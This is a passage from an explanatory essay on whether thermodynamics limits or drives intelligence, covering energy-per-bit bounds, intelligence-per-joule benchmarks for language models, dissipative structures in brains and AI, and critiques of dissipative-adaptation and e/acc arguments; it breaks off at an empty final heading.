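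If the structure cuts the number of erasures by a factor of Γ, Perrier proves that it must contain at least log₂ Γ bits of information about the class of tasks, give or take a constant. Any of those bits that the training data did not supply must be written in irreversibly, so

energy to install the structure ≥ F × kT ln 2 × (log₂ Γ − bits supplied by the data).

Perrier's example is a class of logic puzzles with 100 yes-or-no variables, all of which have the same 1,024 solutions. A solver without this information must try 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. With an F of 10⁹, that takes roughly 3.6 × 10¹⁸ joules per puzzle, or about two weeks of the world's electricity. A solver that stores a description of the solution set tries only 1,024 combinations and uses about 3 × 10⁻⁹ joules. The description takes about 1,100 bits. If five sample solutions supply 500 of them, writing the other 600 takes at least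 2 × 10⁻⁹ joules, so the description saves more energy on the first puzzle than was used to write it. With eleven suitable samples, the data determine the whole set, and the minimum energy for writing the description falls to zero.

This explains in principle why training can save energy later, but the bound is too low to be very informative about real training. A thousandfold saving requires only ten bits of structure. The bound includes the energy to write those bits but not the energy to find them, and training an AI model consists mostly of finding them. The proof also assumes a kind of search in which the work doubles with every extra bit of the program it is looking for, and gradient descent doesn't work like that.

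### Bits learned and bits of control

Takahashi and Hayashi measure information instead of test scores. They measure learning as the number of new bits a learner gains about the hidden structure of its environment, divided by the energy used inside a stated boundary. Their learning bound, about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule at room temperature, gives a scale for comparison.

"Epiplexity" is a term for the structure a learner has captured. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), which introduced the term, defines it as what an observer with limited computing power can learn from data, excluding whatever looks random to that observer. The output of a good pseudorandom number generator contains almost no epiplexity, even though a short program produced it.

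The measure is exact only when the benchmark's designer specifies the hidden structure, as in a simulated world with known rules. Nobody can list the hidden structure behind ordinary English text, so Takahashi and Hayashi suggest measuring how much a model compresses the text, since a model that predicts text better can encode it in fewer bits.

Their other measure is control per joule, where control is an agent's "empowerment", the largest amount of information that its choice of actions can transmit to what its sensors later detect. A robot that can reliably put a box in any of eight places has three bits of empowerment, and a robot whose motors are disconnected has none. If each placement uses 60 joules, the first robot gets 0.05 bits of control per joule.

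Empowerment is a property of the robot's body and surroundings rather than of the program that runs it. A bad controller and a good one in the same robot have the same empowerment, though they may use different amounts of energy. Takahashi and Hayashi acknowledge this, and also that learning a lot of structure doesn't guarantee success at any goal. Their measures therefore describe things that intelligence needs rather than intelligence as a whole.

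They ask anyone who publishes such figures to state:

- which energy counts, such as computing, sensors, motors and cooling, and where the meter sits;
- whether the system stored energy or did work on its surroundings;
- what "doing nothing" means and how much energy it uses, if the figure includes only the extra energy for acting;
- how finely the measurement distinguishes states, and how much noise it assumes;
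- how long an episode lasts, how often the system takes measurements and what it resets afterwards;
- how much time and average power the system used;
- how they estimated the number of bits.

The item on doing nothing is needed because, if waiting is counted as using no energy, an agent could seem to gain control without using any by letting the environment change on its own. For robots, Takahashi and Hayashi recommend counting all the energy used during the episode.

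### A tenth of a bit per joule

They illustrate the checklist with two language models from *Pythia* (2023), a set of models of different sizes trained on the same text in the same order. One has 410 million parameters and the other 1 billion, and both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the smaller model has a perplexity of 10.83. This is the uncertainty of a choice among 10.83 equally likely options, so the model needs log₂ 10.83, or 3.44, bits to encode each token. The larger model has a perplexity of 7.92 and needs 2.98 bits. Over a billion such tokens, the larger model saves about 4.5 × 10⁸ bits.

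Takahashi and Hayashi estimate the training energy from the usual formula of 6 × parameters × tokens, assuming 2.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule and counting only the graphics chips. This gives 2.9 × 10⁹ joules for the smaller model and 7.3 × 10⁹ for the larger. The gain from the extra energy is therefore

4.5 × 10⁸ bits ÷ 4.4 × 10⁹ joules ≈ 0.1 bits per joule.

That is more than 21 orders of magnitude below the Landauer scale. But the figure of a billion tokens is arbitrary, and the saving grows in proportion to the length of the stream while the training energy stays the same. The last column of the table adds the extra energy needed to run the larger model over the stream, assuming 2 FLOP per parameter per token and the same energy per operation.

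| Tokens in the stream | Bits per joule, training only | Bits per joule, training and running |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 1 billion | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 trillion | 100 | 50 |
| 1,000 trillion | 100,000 | 94 |

Every row uses the same two models. The saving measures how useful a model's learning is over a particular stream. It can't be the amount the model has learned, because at a trillion tokens the larger model saves 28 times as many bits as its parameters could hold at 16 bits each. The distance from the Landauer scale is therefore not a property of the models, and Takahashi and Hayashi present the 0.1 as dependent on their conventions.

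The choice of score also determines which model looks efficient. About two-thirds of the way through training, the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, got 21% of the LAMBADA answers right, and the largest, with 12 billion, got 68%. By then the largest had used roughly 170 times as much training energy, so the smallest had more than 50 times the accuracy per joule, even though it was too inaccurate for anyone who needs the right answer most of the time.

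### Why each joule teaches less

As developers train models with more computing, the models' predictions improve, but by less and less. Researchers often fit this with a power law,

ℓ(C) = ℓ_min + a × C⁻ˢ,

where ℓ is the number of bits needed per token, C is the training computation, and ℓ_min, a and s are constants. Compared with a baseline that needs ℓ₀ bits per token, the saving over N tokens is

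G = N × (ℓ₀ − ℓ(C)).

If the hardware does γ operations per joule, the training energy is C ÷ γ. Differentiating G with respect to that energy gives the number of bits that one more joule saves:

dG/dE = N × γ × a × s × C⁻⁽ˢ⁺¹⁾.

If s is 0.05, using ten times as much computation reduces the gain from an extra joule by a factor of 10^1.05, or about 11. This is because each tenfold increase in computation saves almost as many bits as the one before but takes ten times as much energy.

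This formula contains no thermodynamic constant. Takahashi and Hayashi attribute the diminishing returns to the way learning algorithms converge and to engineering losses, such as idle hardware, moving data and cooling. Present training uses so much more energy than the Landauer scale that the physical limit can't be causing the diminishing returns. The algorithms seem to matter more than the engineering, because engineering losses lower γ in the formula, which reduces the gain at every scale by the same factor. These losses would make the returns fall faster only if larger runs wasted more energy per operation.

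### Accuracy per watt and per joule

Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, asked whether laptops and desktop computers could take over some of the work that data centres do. They tested more than 20 models that use at most 20 billion parameters for each token, on eight kinds of accelerator from companies including Apple, Nvidia and AMD. The questions, about a million in all, came from real ChatGPT conversations, a collection of reasoning problems and two knowledge exams. They defined intelligence per watt as average accuracy divided by average power, and intelligence per joule as average accuracy divided by average energy per question.

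For 88.7% of the questions, at least one of the small models could give a correct answer. The best pairing of a single model with a local machine answered 23.2% correctly in 2023 and 71.3% in 2025, and its accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute a factor of 3.1 to better models and 1.7 to better hardware. The first factor is the rise in accuracy, and the second is the fall in power from about 290 to 170 watts. They also report an 18-fold gain in accuracy per joule from April 2024 to August 2025, most of it from hardware, because newer machines finish sooner as well as using less power.

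For chat questions, "accuracy" means that an AI judge rated the small model's answer at least as good as one from a much larger model. The energy figures cover only the accelerator, and the software that measures power can be wrong by 10–15%. The study also ran one question at a time, which suits a laptop but not a data centre. When Nvidia's B200 handled 64 questions together, accuracy per joule rose 11- to 20-fold, comparable to the 18-fold gain from better models and hardware.

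A revised version adds tests of agents that carry out command-line tasks. The table shows the results for one model, MiniMax-M2.5, on a desktop Mac and on a server with eight H100 chips. The Mac ran a compressed copy of the model so that it would fit in memory.

| | Desktop Mac | Server |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed correctly | 37.5% | 39.7% |
| Power | 295 watts | 1,151 watts |
| Time per task | 22.3 seconds | 2.0 seconds |
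| Energy per task | 6,580 joules | 2,300 joules |
| Percentage points per watt | 0.127 | 0.034 |
| Successes per million joules | 57 | 173 |

The Mac is 3.7 times better per watt, but the server is three times better per joule. Power matters when a machine would overheat or drain its battery, while the electricity bill depends on energy.

The revision also tests an iPhone and reports that it gets about seven times the accuracy per watt of a desktop Mac running the same small model. But the accuracy and power figures in the same comparison give a factor of nearly 22. The phone's accuracy per joule is only twice the Mac's, because the phone takes 37 seconds per question and the Mac takes 3.5.

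### The value of an answer

Accuracy counts a correct answer to a trivia question and a correct engineering drawing as one success each. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced it with two scores: what an expert would have been paid for the same work minus the cost of running the AI, and the expert's time saved. The study used 220 professional tasks from 44 occupations. If an AI judge rated the AI's work worse than the expert's, that work received no credit, but the energy used to produce it still counted.

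The most capable of their five models, GLM 5.2, produced $72 of net value per task and used 0.43 million joules, or about 120 watt-hours. Gemma 4 31B produced 56% as much value with 23% of the energy, or about 2.5 times the value per joule. Measuring value per joule instead of value per task also changed which occupations ranked highest. Engineering tasks were worth about 10% more each than software tasks, but software tasks were worth about 27% more per joule.

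The results depended heavily on the human standard. When Zeinali and colleagues compared GLM 5.2 with experts who had used AI, the model's value per joule fell by 70%, although its work and energy use were the same. The judge is another weak point, since its verdicts matched those of human experts on only 23 of the 32 comparisons they checked.

### Same tasks, same meter

These measures can help people choose between systems that attempt the same tasks, provided the answers are graded the same way and the same energy uses are counted. A company can use them to choose a model or a chip, and researchers can check whether a new method saves energy without making the answers worse. Panigrahy and colleagues compare energy figures only when they come from the same machine and use the same measurement boundary.

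People and machines can do the same tasks too, but it is harder to agree on which energy to count for a person. GLM 5.2 saved experts an average of 1.64 hours per task. In that time, a 20-watt brain uses about 0.12 million joules and a 100-watt body about 0.59 million. The model's 0.43 million joules falls between the two. These figures exclude the energy used to cool the machine and to raise the expert.

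Comparing brains with data centres in general is harder still, because they don't perform the same set of tasks. A data centre may be answering questions, generating video and training a new model at once, while a brain also controls breathing and balance. Someone would have to assign each task a weight before dividing by a brain's 20 watts or a data centre's gigawatt, and the result would depend mostly on those weights.

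## Are brains and AI systems dissipative structures?

Measures of intelligence per joule count the energy a mind uses. Another idea is that a mind is a pattern that exists only because energy flows through it. Ilya Prigogine called such patterns dissipative structures and won the 1977 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his theory of them. Several authors have applied the term to brains and AI, but how well it fits depends on which part of the system they mean.

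### Rolls in a layer of water

The standard example of a dissipative structure is a thin layer of fluid heated from below. Suppose water fills a 3-millimetre gap between two metal plates, and the lower plate is 1 °C warmer. Heat passes upwards by conduction while the water stays still. If a patch of warm water starts to rise, friction slows it and it loses its extra heat before it gets far. At a difference of 3 or 4 °C, warm patches rise faster than they cool, and more warm water follows them. The water then circulates in rolls, rising on one side of each roll and sinking on the other. The rolls last as long as heat flows through the layer and disappear within seconds when it stops.

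The threshold depends on the Rayleigh number,

Ra = g × a × ΔT × d³ ÷ (ν × κ),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, a is how much the fluid expands per degree, ΔT is the temperature difference, d is the depth, ν is the viscosity and κ measures how fast heat spreads through the fluid. Between rigid plates, rolls appear at an Ra of about 1,700.

This order doesn't break the second law, because the layer exports entropy. Suppose 10 watts enter at 304 kelvin and leave at 300. Dividing heat by temperature gives the entropy flow, which is 0.0329 joules per kelvin entering each second and 0.0333 leaving. The layer exports the entropy it produces, which is the difference between these figures, so its own entropy can stay constant.

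Gaspard (2025), in *From the thermodynamics of irreversible processes to dissipative structures and active matter*, explains a theorem that Prigogine and Paul Glansdorff proved in 1954. A system's entropy production is a sum of forces, such as temperature differences, multiplied by the flows they drive. Prigogine and Glansdorff showed that, under steady outside conditions, changes in the forces always act to reduce this sum. If the flows are proportional to the forces, the sum must fall to a minimum, which makes the steady state stable. Far from equilibrium the proportionality can fail, so the steady state may become unstable and a pattern may replace it. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a pattern will form or imply that it would be intelligent.

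*Dissipative Learning* (Caraffa, 2026) lists four conditions for a dissipative structure. The system must exchange energy or matter with its surroundings, stay far from equilibrium, have nonlinear feedback that can amplify small disturbances, and export entropy. These conditions don't single out convection rolls, because a refrigerator with a thermostat arguably meets them too. *First-Order Recoverability Collapse in Self-Referential Information Decoders* (Van Rooyen, 2026) points out that engineers specify a refrigerator's organisation in advance, and that this organisation remains when the refrigerator is unplugged. Convection rolls have no designer, appear only past a threshold, and last only while the flow continues.

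### A brain that wears out as it works

A living brain meets all four conditions. It takes in glucose and oxygen, keeps its neurons charged, amplifies small inputs when a neuron crosses its firing threshold, and gives off 20 watts of heat.

Díaz Cisternas (2026), in *Neural Computation Runs on Dissipative Structures Under Cyclic Calibration*, argues that neurons use up their own working parts when they compute. A synapse sends a signal by emptying a tiny packet of chemicals, which takes less than a millisecond, but building, filling and positioning a new packet takes much longer. Under heavy use, the supply of packets runs down and the receptors on the other side become less sensitive, so the strength of the brain's connections drifts during the day. Díaz Cisternas thinks that because neurons depend on one another's signals, the brain can't recalibrate them a few at a time and has to suspend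 normal work, and that this is why animals sleep.

There is some evidence for this. In mice kept awake, a smaller share of the packets was ready for release, and the need for sleep builds up faster during active waking than quiet waking. But Díaz Cisternas only reinterprets existing experiments. The theory's main prediction is that the need for sleep depends on how hard circuits have worked rather than on hours awake, which doesn't clearly distinguish it from the older view that sleep scales back synapses that learning has strengthened.

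A brain's electrical activity depends on a continuous flow of energy, but memories can outlast that activity for a while. In some heart operations, surgeons cool the patient and halt the circulation until the activity stops, and patients can wake with their memories intact. It is therefore safer to say that a brain contains dissipative structures than that it is one.

### Weights, a running model and the industry around it

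AI has a much sharper division between stored order and activity.

| System | Does its order outlast the flow? | Does its order arise without a designer? | Is there a known threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convection rolls | No | Yes | Yes |
| Refrigerator | Yes | No | No |
| Weights on a disk | Yes | Partly, since training finds them | No |
| Running model | No | No, the weights and program fix it | No |
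| Users, data, retraining and supply | No | Partly | No |

A model's weights are not a dissipative structure, because they remain on a disk with the power off. A copy made years later can be identical to the last bit. Training the weights takes a great deal of energy, but they persist afterward without it, as a fired clay pot keeps its shape after it cools.

A running model is a closer match, because the voltages that represent its intermediate results disappear without power. But it still resembles a refrigerator more than a convection roll in two respects. Its operator can save those results, switch the machine off and resume later. A chip that gave off a tenth as much heat could also produce the same answers, whereas convection rolls disappear if the heat flow falls far enough.

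The best candidate for a dissipative structure in AI is the whole loop around the model. Users pay for answers, the revenue buys chips and electricity, and records of use can help train the next model, which attracts more users. Chips fail and models go out of date, so the loop lasts only while money, power and parts keep arriving. Companies plan most of the pieces, but no one designed the whole loop. A railway or a fishing industry fits this description equally well, so while it may help explain why the AI industry persists, it can't explain why a model can prove a theorem.

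### Forgetting as dissipation

Caraffa applies Prigogine's conditions to a network during training. The incoming flow is data, the state far from equilibrium is a set of structured weights rather than random ones, and the exported entropy is what the network forgets. Developers cause much of this forgetting deliberately. Weight decay, for example, shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, which helps stop the network from memorising its examples. If the data stopped while the decay continued, the learned structure would fade, much as convection rolls do when the heating stops. But developers can also stop the decay and save the weights, which preserves the structure without any flow of data.

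The comparison with convection is an analogy, since data are not a flow of energy. Caraffa also offers a theorem that rests on three assumptions: that the measure of information doesn't depend on how one labels the parameters, that a learner's beliefs have the greatest entropy its constraints allow, and that the best process is infinitely slow. Caraffa concludes that a learner should measure its departure from a reference belief by the Fisher–Rao distance, which reflects how easily one could tell two probability distributions apart. An older theorem by Nikolai Čencov shows that this is the only suitable measure. Caraffa's proof then adopts the square of the distance as "the natural choice", without establishing that the distance should be squared. Caraffa also acknowledges that real training is far from infinitely slow.

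The same assumptions give a minimum power. Suppose a belief about some quantity has a variance of 1/τ, and changes in the world add γ to that variance every second. Restoring the belief after a short time t takes

½ log₂(1 + γτt) ≈ γτt ÷ (2 ln 2) bits.

At the Landauer limit of kT ln 2 per bit, keeping the belief up to date requires a power of at least

γ × τ × kT ÷ 2.

Caraffa's printed derivation leaves out the 1 inside the logarithm, which stands for the uncertainty already there, and the result doesn't follow without it. Caraffa also describes the minimum as independent of precision, but this is true only after setting τ to 1.

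### When unchecked output piles up

According to van Rooyen, the better candidate for a dissipative structure is a deployed system's operating loop, not its training, because training produces weights that need no flow to maintain them. In the operating loop, the system produces output, something checks it, and unchecked output can return as input, as when an agent keeps building on its own untested code.

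The model is a queue. Any output still unchecked at its deadline goes out anyway and creates α new tasks on average. If loads are fractions of the checker's capacity, and θ is the deadline divided by the average time a check takes, the total load x satisfies

x = ℓ + α × x × e^(−θ(1 − x)),

where ℓ is the load from outside and the exponential is the share of outputs that miss the deadline. (Once x passes 1, that share is simply 1.)

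With an α of 0.5, a θ of 5 and an outside load of 60%, the system can run steadily at a total load of 66%, where about 18% of outputs miss the deadline. It can also get stuck at 120%, where every output misses the deadline and the resulting tasks keep the checker overloaded. The model predicts that the system will collapse suddenly if the outside load rises to 65%, and that it can then recover only if the outside load falls below 50%. If α is 1 or more, the system can't recover through a lower outside load, so operators have to clear the backlog or block the tasks that late outputs create.

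The formula for missed deadlines is exact for simple queues, but feeding it back into the load is an approximation, and a simulation with these settings collapsed at about 50% instead of 65%. Van Rooyen also ran an experiment in which a computer solved linear equations and a programmed rule added new tasks after each missed deadline. With a θ of 8, eight runs collapsed at outside loads between 69% and 80%, compared with a predicted 80%. The load had to fall to about 16% before the system recovered, because the backlog took so long to clear. This is good evidence that such feedback causes sudden collapse, but the experiment didn't include an AI model, and the value of α in real AI systems is unknown.

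The link to Prigogine is looser. Convection creates order above its threshold, while this loop is orderly below its threshold and loses that order when it crosses it. The equation, which could also describe a call centre swamped by repeat callers, has no energy term, so a more efficient chip running at the same speed would collapse at the same load. For these reasons van Rooyen calls the loop a dissipative structure only "in the informational sense", and lists three unproved theorems needed to complete the case.

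### Hurricanes keep order too

Even if brains and AI systems were clearly dissipative structures, it wouldn't follow that dissipation makes them intelligent. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (Djordjevic, 2026) points out that hurricanes and flames also maintain order by using energy, and no one thinks they are intelligent.

Djordjevic proposes useful information, which he defines as

I(M; Z | H).

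This is the number of bits that a system's internal state M provides about Z, the future facts that matter to its survival or goals, beyond what its recent observations H already reveal. The system must also be able to act on this information. A hurricane's winds carry information about where it will be tomorrow, but the hurricane doesn't use it to steer towards warm water.

A toy example shows how the criterion works. An agent sees two random bits and must choose an action, and only the first bit determines which action is right. Three agents each train for eight rounds. The first learns the rule and stores only the first bit, the second memorises all four combinations, and the third stores only the second bit. Djordjevic assumes that the second agent erases three bits per round, because it has to look up an entry in its table, and that the others erase two.

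| Agent | Bits stored | Useful bits | Bits erased | Useful bits per bit erased | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule learner | 1 | 1 | 16 | 0.063 | 1.00 |
| Memoriser of all four cases | 2 | 1 | 24 | 0.042 | 0.54 |
| Memoriser of the irrelevant bit | 1 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0.00 |

Reach is the share of 1,000 test environments in which the agent does well enough. These environments have up to four irrelevant bits. The rule learner and the full memoriser both get every answer right in training, but the memoriser often fails when new irrelevant bits appear.

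The rule learner and the agent that stores the irrelevant bit dissipate the same minimum energy, about 5 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, but only the rule learner has learned anything useful. That supports the objection. The criterion isn't enough on its own, though, because the rule learner and the full memoriser have the same amount of useful information and only reach distinguishes them. The difference in their efficiency also comes directly from the assumed number of erasures.

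Djordjevic accepts that someone has to decide which facts matter. For an animal, survival is a natural choice, but for an AI system people have to specify the goals. Once they have, neither useful information nor reach involves energy. Energy is relevant only to how efficiently the system learned.

### Is there a number for the ceiling?

Prigogine's theory sets no maximum for intelligence, but Caraffa's formula gives a minimum power for keeping a belief up to date. If γτ is 1 per second, that minimum is 2 × 10⁻²¹ watts per belief at room temperature. A trillion beliefs would need at least 2 × 10⁻⁹ watts, and a single H100 chip draws more than 300 billion times that. The formula also doesn't specify how many beliefs a given ability requires.

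Van Rooyen's model gives a different kind of limit, on how much unchecked work a system can safely pass on to itself, however intelligent it is. To rule out sudden collapse, checks must intercept enough new tasks that, on average, fewer than 1 ÷ (1 + θ) get through for each unchecked output. With an α of 0.5 and a θ of 5, checks must intercept more than two-thirds of new tasks.

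## Does thermodynamics push the world towards more intelligence?

Some writers go much further than Prigogine. They claim that open systems evolve to use and dissipate more and more energy, and that intelligence is the latest means of doing so. On this view, physics sets no ceiling on intelligence and might even guarantee its growth. The claim draws on at least five scientific ideas, which concern different quantities and vary widely in how much evidence supports them.

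### England's equation

The most careful version of the idea is the physicist Jeremy England's, which he calls dissipative adaptation. He starts from a relation that Gavin Crooks published in 1999. Under this relation, a sequence of molecular events that releases heat Q into surroundings at temperature T is e^(Q/kT) times as likely as its reverse. This is why we never see the frictional heat in a billiard table set the balls rolling again.

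Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, used the relation to compare two possible futures, A and B, for a collection of particles that an outside force keeps driving. In simplified notation, their result is

ln(P(A) ÷ P(B)) = Δ ln Ω + Δ ln R + ΔΨ − ΔΦ.

Each Δ is the value for A minus the value for B. P is the chance of reaching the outcome in a given time, and Ω is the number of microscopic arrangements that fit it. R is the chance of going back to the start if the driving runs in reverse. Ψ is the average heat released on the way, in units of kT, and Φ reflects how much that heat varies from one attempt to the next.

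If the other terms are equal, an outcome that releases 10 kT more heat on the way is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely. But the other terms are rarely equal. Perunov and colleagues warn that the outcome that releases the most heat is not necessarily likely, because the amount released may also vary a lot. Releasing more heat also makes a process harder to reverse, so a rise in Ψ may come with an equal fall in R and leave P unchanged. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) similarly notes that the theory favours a path that absorbs work over its own reverse, but not necessarily over completely different paths from the same start.

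In the paper's simplest example, a particle sits in the middle of three states, with a barrier of height E on each side. The left-hand state and its barrier rise and fall together, so a particle that has jumped left always faces the same barrier on its way back. If E is 10 kT, the particle jumps left about 27 times as often as right, averaged over a cycle, and a typical leftward jump releases about 5 kT of heat. The particle favours the direction that releases more heat, but only because the example keeps the chance of return equal on both sides.

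The effect does seem to occur in some systems, though none of the three described here was intelligent. Perunov and colleagues report a simulated chemical mixture that came to resonate at the frequency driving it, and they cite an experiment in which silver nanorods assembled to match the colour of the light shining on them. *Quantum dissipative adaptation* (2021) found a similar tendency in a simple quantum system.

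An earlier result of England's, from 2013, concerned things that copy themselves. People usually read it as saying that the entropy produced by each copying, in units of k, is at least ln(g/δ), where g is the rate at which each individual copies itself and δ the rate at which it falls back into its ingredients. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, extended the bound to a population of n and got

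entropy per copy ≥ ln(g/δ) + ln n.

This would have to hold for arbitrarily large n, which would require infinite dissipation. Kolchinsky concludes that no real replicator can have both rates fixed in this way. Real organisms instead decay into waste, so no universal law connects their growth and decay to their dissipation.

### The most entropy in the least time

The maximum entropy production principle is the bolder claim that a system far from equilibrium settles into whatever state produces entropy fastest. Its best-known success concerns the climate. Heat flows from the tropics to the poles, which reduces the temperature difference between them. This process produces no entropy when there is no flow, or when the flow is so strong that the temperatures are equal. In a simple two-region model, entropy production peaks when the temperature difference is about half what it would be with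 no flow.

Calculations of this kind fitted the global pattern of temperature and cloud surprisingly well, according to *The climate system and the second law of thermodynamics* (2021). But the principle appears to fail for vertical heat flows, which account for most of the Earth's entropy production, and it cannot explain past climates or future warming.

The maximum entropy production principle also has a weak theoretical basis. Roderick Dewar tried to derive it in *Information theory explanation of the fluctuation theorem* (2003). Bruers (2007), in *A discussion on maximum entropy production and information theory*, found that near equilibrium this derivation gives minimum entropy production instead, in line with Prigogine's theorem. A later derivation of Dewar's works only near equilibrium, and living things are far from it. Dewar has since defended the principle as a method of inference,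 a way to turn assumptions about a system into predictions.

Some authors nevertheless apply it to human history. *Maximum Entropy Production Principle of Thermodynamics for the Birth and Evolution* (2025) treats tools and fire as efficient ways to produce entropy. *External Entropy Production and Human Evolution toward Multi-body Life* (2026) proposes that nature selected the brain to produce entropy, and says that humans produce over 2,000 times as much entropy outside their bodies as inside. Energy use alone gives a ratio of about 25, since the world uses about 2,500 watts per person and a body uses about 100. The higher figure may include the heat that greenhouse gases trap, which would bring the ratio to about 1,900. Neither ratio is evidence about why brains evolved, because both describe what people with brains have done.

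### Flow, density and open futures

In 1996, the engineer Adrian Bejan proposed that a flow system can persist only if its shape evolves to give easier access to whatever flows through it. This is known as the constructal law. Bejan began with the practical problem of laying out a small amount of highly conductive material to cool electronics, and found that branching layouts work well. He and others have since applied the law to rivers, lungs and cities. It is a useful guide to design when an engineer has chosen what flows and what counts as easier access. As a law of nature, it specifies neither, which makes it hard to refute. It also doesn't imply that total dissipation must rise, because an easier route can carry the same flow with less dissipation.

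The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson measures a system's complexity by its energy rate density, the power it uses per kilogram. The Sun produces about 0.0002 watts per kilogram and a human brain uses about 14, so the brain ranks higher, as he would expect. But a two-kilowatt hairdryer that weighs half a kilogram uses 4,000 watts per kilogram, which ranks it above the brain. Chaisson's defenders can reasonably answer that one should compare systems of the same kind, and that each kind has an optimal range. However, the measure then can't be used to rank a brain above a star, because they are different kinds of system.

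Sandberg points out that a higher power density can make computing harder. Suppose a spherical computer works near the Landauer limit and can shed only so much heat through each square metre of its surface. Doubling the power per kilogram halves the largest radius it can have. At that size, the computer has an eighth of the volume and a quarter of the total power, so it can erase only a quarter as many bits per second.

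Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer took a different approach in 2013 with what they called causal entropic forces. They defined a force

F = T × (gradient of S),

where S is the entropy of all the paths a system could take over some future period, and T here is a constant that sets the force's strength. The force pushes the system towards states that leave more futures open. In their simulations it made a cart swing up a pole and balance it, and made disks solve puzzles that resembled tool use and cooperation.

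These are striking results for such a short formula, but the programmers had to add the force to the simulations, since a real pole on an unattended cart falls over. Computing the force already requires the ability to predict possible futures, which is a large part of intelligence. The entropy in the formula also counts possible paths, not heat, so the simulations aren't evidence about dissipation. In *The New Yorker*, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis objected on psychological grounds that an ape offered a grape takes it rather than waiting to keep its options open.

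### From a conjecture to "inevitable"

Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, tries to explain why intelligence exists at all. He defines it as

χ = W ÷ I,

where W is the work that an agent causes in its surroundings and I is the information it irreversibly processes, in nats (a nat is 1.44 bits). He measures W by the extra dissipation that follows from the agent's actions, compared with what would have happened if it had stayed passive. This builds part of the conclusion into the definition. Someone who drops a match in a dry forest would score very highly. Fagan does offer a second version that counts only work towards a specified goal, but people have to supply the goal.

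He then introduces "a conjecture" that strongly driven systems tend to favour structures that run down energy differences faster. He argues that when an obstacle blocks the direct route, a system that can predict and plan will find routes that a simpler one can't. This is a plausible account of what intelligence can do. But one subsection later he writes that the formation of goal-directed control "is inevitable", without having given a proof or experiment in between. He supports the general tendency by citing Dewar's 2003 paper, whose derivation Bruers had criticised.

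Fagan also cites convection rolls, which he says emerge because they are the best way to carry heat under the circumstances. Rolls carry more heat than still water, but the standard explanation of how they form doesn't require the heat flow to reach a maximum. Below a threshold temperature difference, no rolls form, so an energy difference can last indefinitely without producing any structure that uses it.

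### Four paths under an unmeasured ceiling

Zhu and Zhu call the growth of complex systems one of the "innate, physical imperatives of the universe", citing the constructal law, and conclude that nobody should halt the growth of AI. They also think that waste heat could push the planet into ecological collapse. Their model has two equations, which in simpler symbols are

D(x) = D₀ − S(x) + A(x)

C(x) = L − D(x).

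Here x is the amount of production that AI manages, as a multiple of what people manage now. D is the world's total rate of dissipation, D₀ is its present value, S is the dissipation AI saves by making things more efficient, and A is the dissipation from AI itself. L is the highest rate the planet can tolerate, and C is the remaining margin.

They expect savings to dominate at first. Their example is shipping, where they say that tens of thousands of kilowatt-hours of computing could plan better routes and save tens of thousands of tonnes of fuel. If so, the fuel saved would contain about ten thousand times the energy used. Later, AI's own growth overtakes the savings. They sketch four paths:

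- Without AI, dissipation grows with the economy until it reaches the ceiling.
- On the "centrist" path, society spends the savings on more AI, and dissipation returns to about its present level.
- On the "environmentalist" path, society keeps much of the savings, and dissipation stays lower.
- On the "accelerationist" path, AI grows until dissipation is just below the ceiling.

Zhu and Zhu recommend staying near the centrist path, since the accelerationist one leaves no room for surprises such as a large solar flare. But they don't fit the curves to data, and they give no value for L and no formulas for S or A. The points where growth takes over (an x of 3) and where it exceeds the ceiling (an x of 10) are suppositions, each introduced with "say". The equations are correct as bookkeeping, but they are consistent with almost any future. If heat alone determines the ceiling, it is probably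 well above present energy use, because all of today's waste heat warms the Earth by only about 0.03 °C.

The recommendation is also hard to reconcile with the imperative. If open systems had to maximise dissipation, society couldn't choose the centrist path, so recommending it makes sense only if the imperative is at most a tendency that policy can override.

### The "will of the universe"

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that wants faster technological growth and opposes most attempts to slow AI down. Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out its physical basis in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Beff Jezos is the online name of Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded the thermodynamic-chip company Extropic, according to the podcast Bankless.

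They cite England's work and write that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and converts it into more entropy. In their view, evolution is a special case of this principle, and intelligence is a faster version of it that helps living things find resources. They also regard capitalism as a form of intelligence, because it directs energy towards the growth of civilisation. The movement aims to follow the "will of the universe" and speed the process up.

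This leaves out the terms in England's equation that can cancel the exponential, and his result is true only with them included. The notes also contain the argument that competition among many varied experiments finds good solutions better than central control does. That argument doesn't depend on thermodynamics, so it might be right even if the physics is wrong, but the evidence for it would have to come from economics and history.

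### Does the second law favour speed?

Under the second law, total entropy can't fall on average, but the law doesn't set how fast it must rise. Petrol in a closed can would produce a lot of entropy by burning, but it can sit there for years, because the molecules need some initial energy to start reacting. How long it sits depends on how much energy they need, which the second law doesn't determine.

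*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a critique of the e/acc argument, applies England's equation to a tree. Sunlight that lands on leaves eventually becomes heat, but so does sunlight that lands on bare soil, so the tree makes little difference to the total. Life makes similarly little difference to the Earth's total. Mercury, which has no life, receives about as much sunlight in total as the Earth does. The lifeless Moon absorbs about 88% of the sunlight that reaches it, compared with about 70% for the Earth.

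The best reply is that intelligence can release energy that nothing else would. Uranium decayed slowly in the ground for billions of years until people built reactors in the 1940s. This is the strongest evidence that intelligence can speed up dissipation once it exists, but it doesn't show that the unused energy made intelligence likely to appear. To show that, someone would have to work out the terms of England's equation for a whole planet, including every chemical barrier between bare rock and a working reactor, and nobody knows how to do that.

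### Do more able systems dissipate more?

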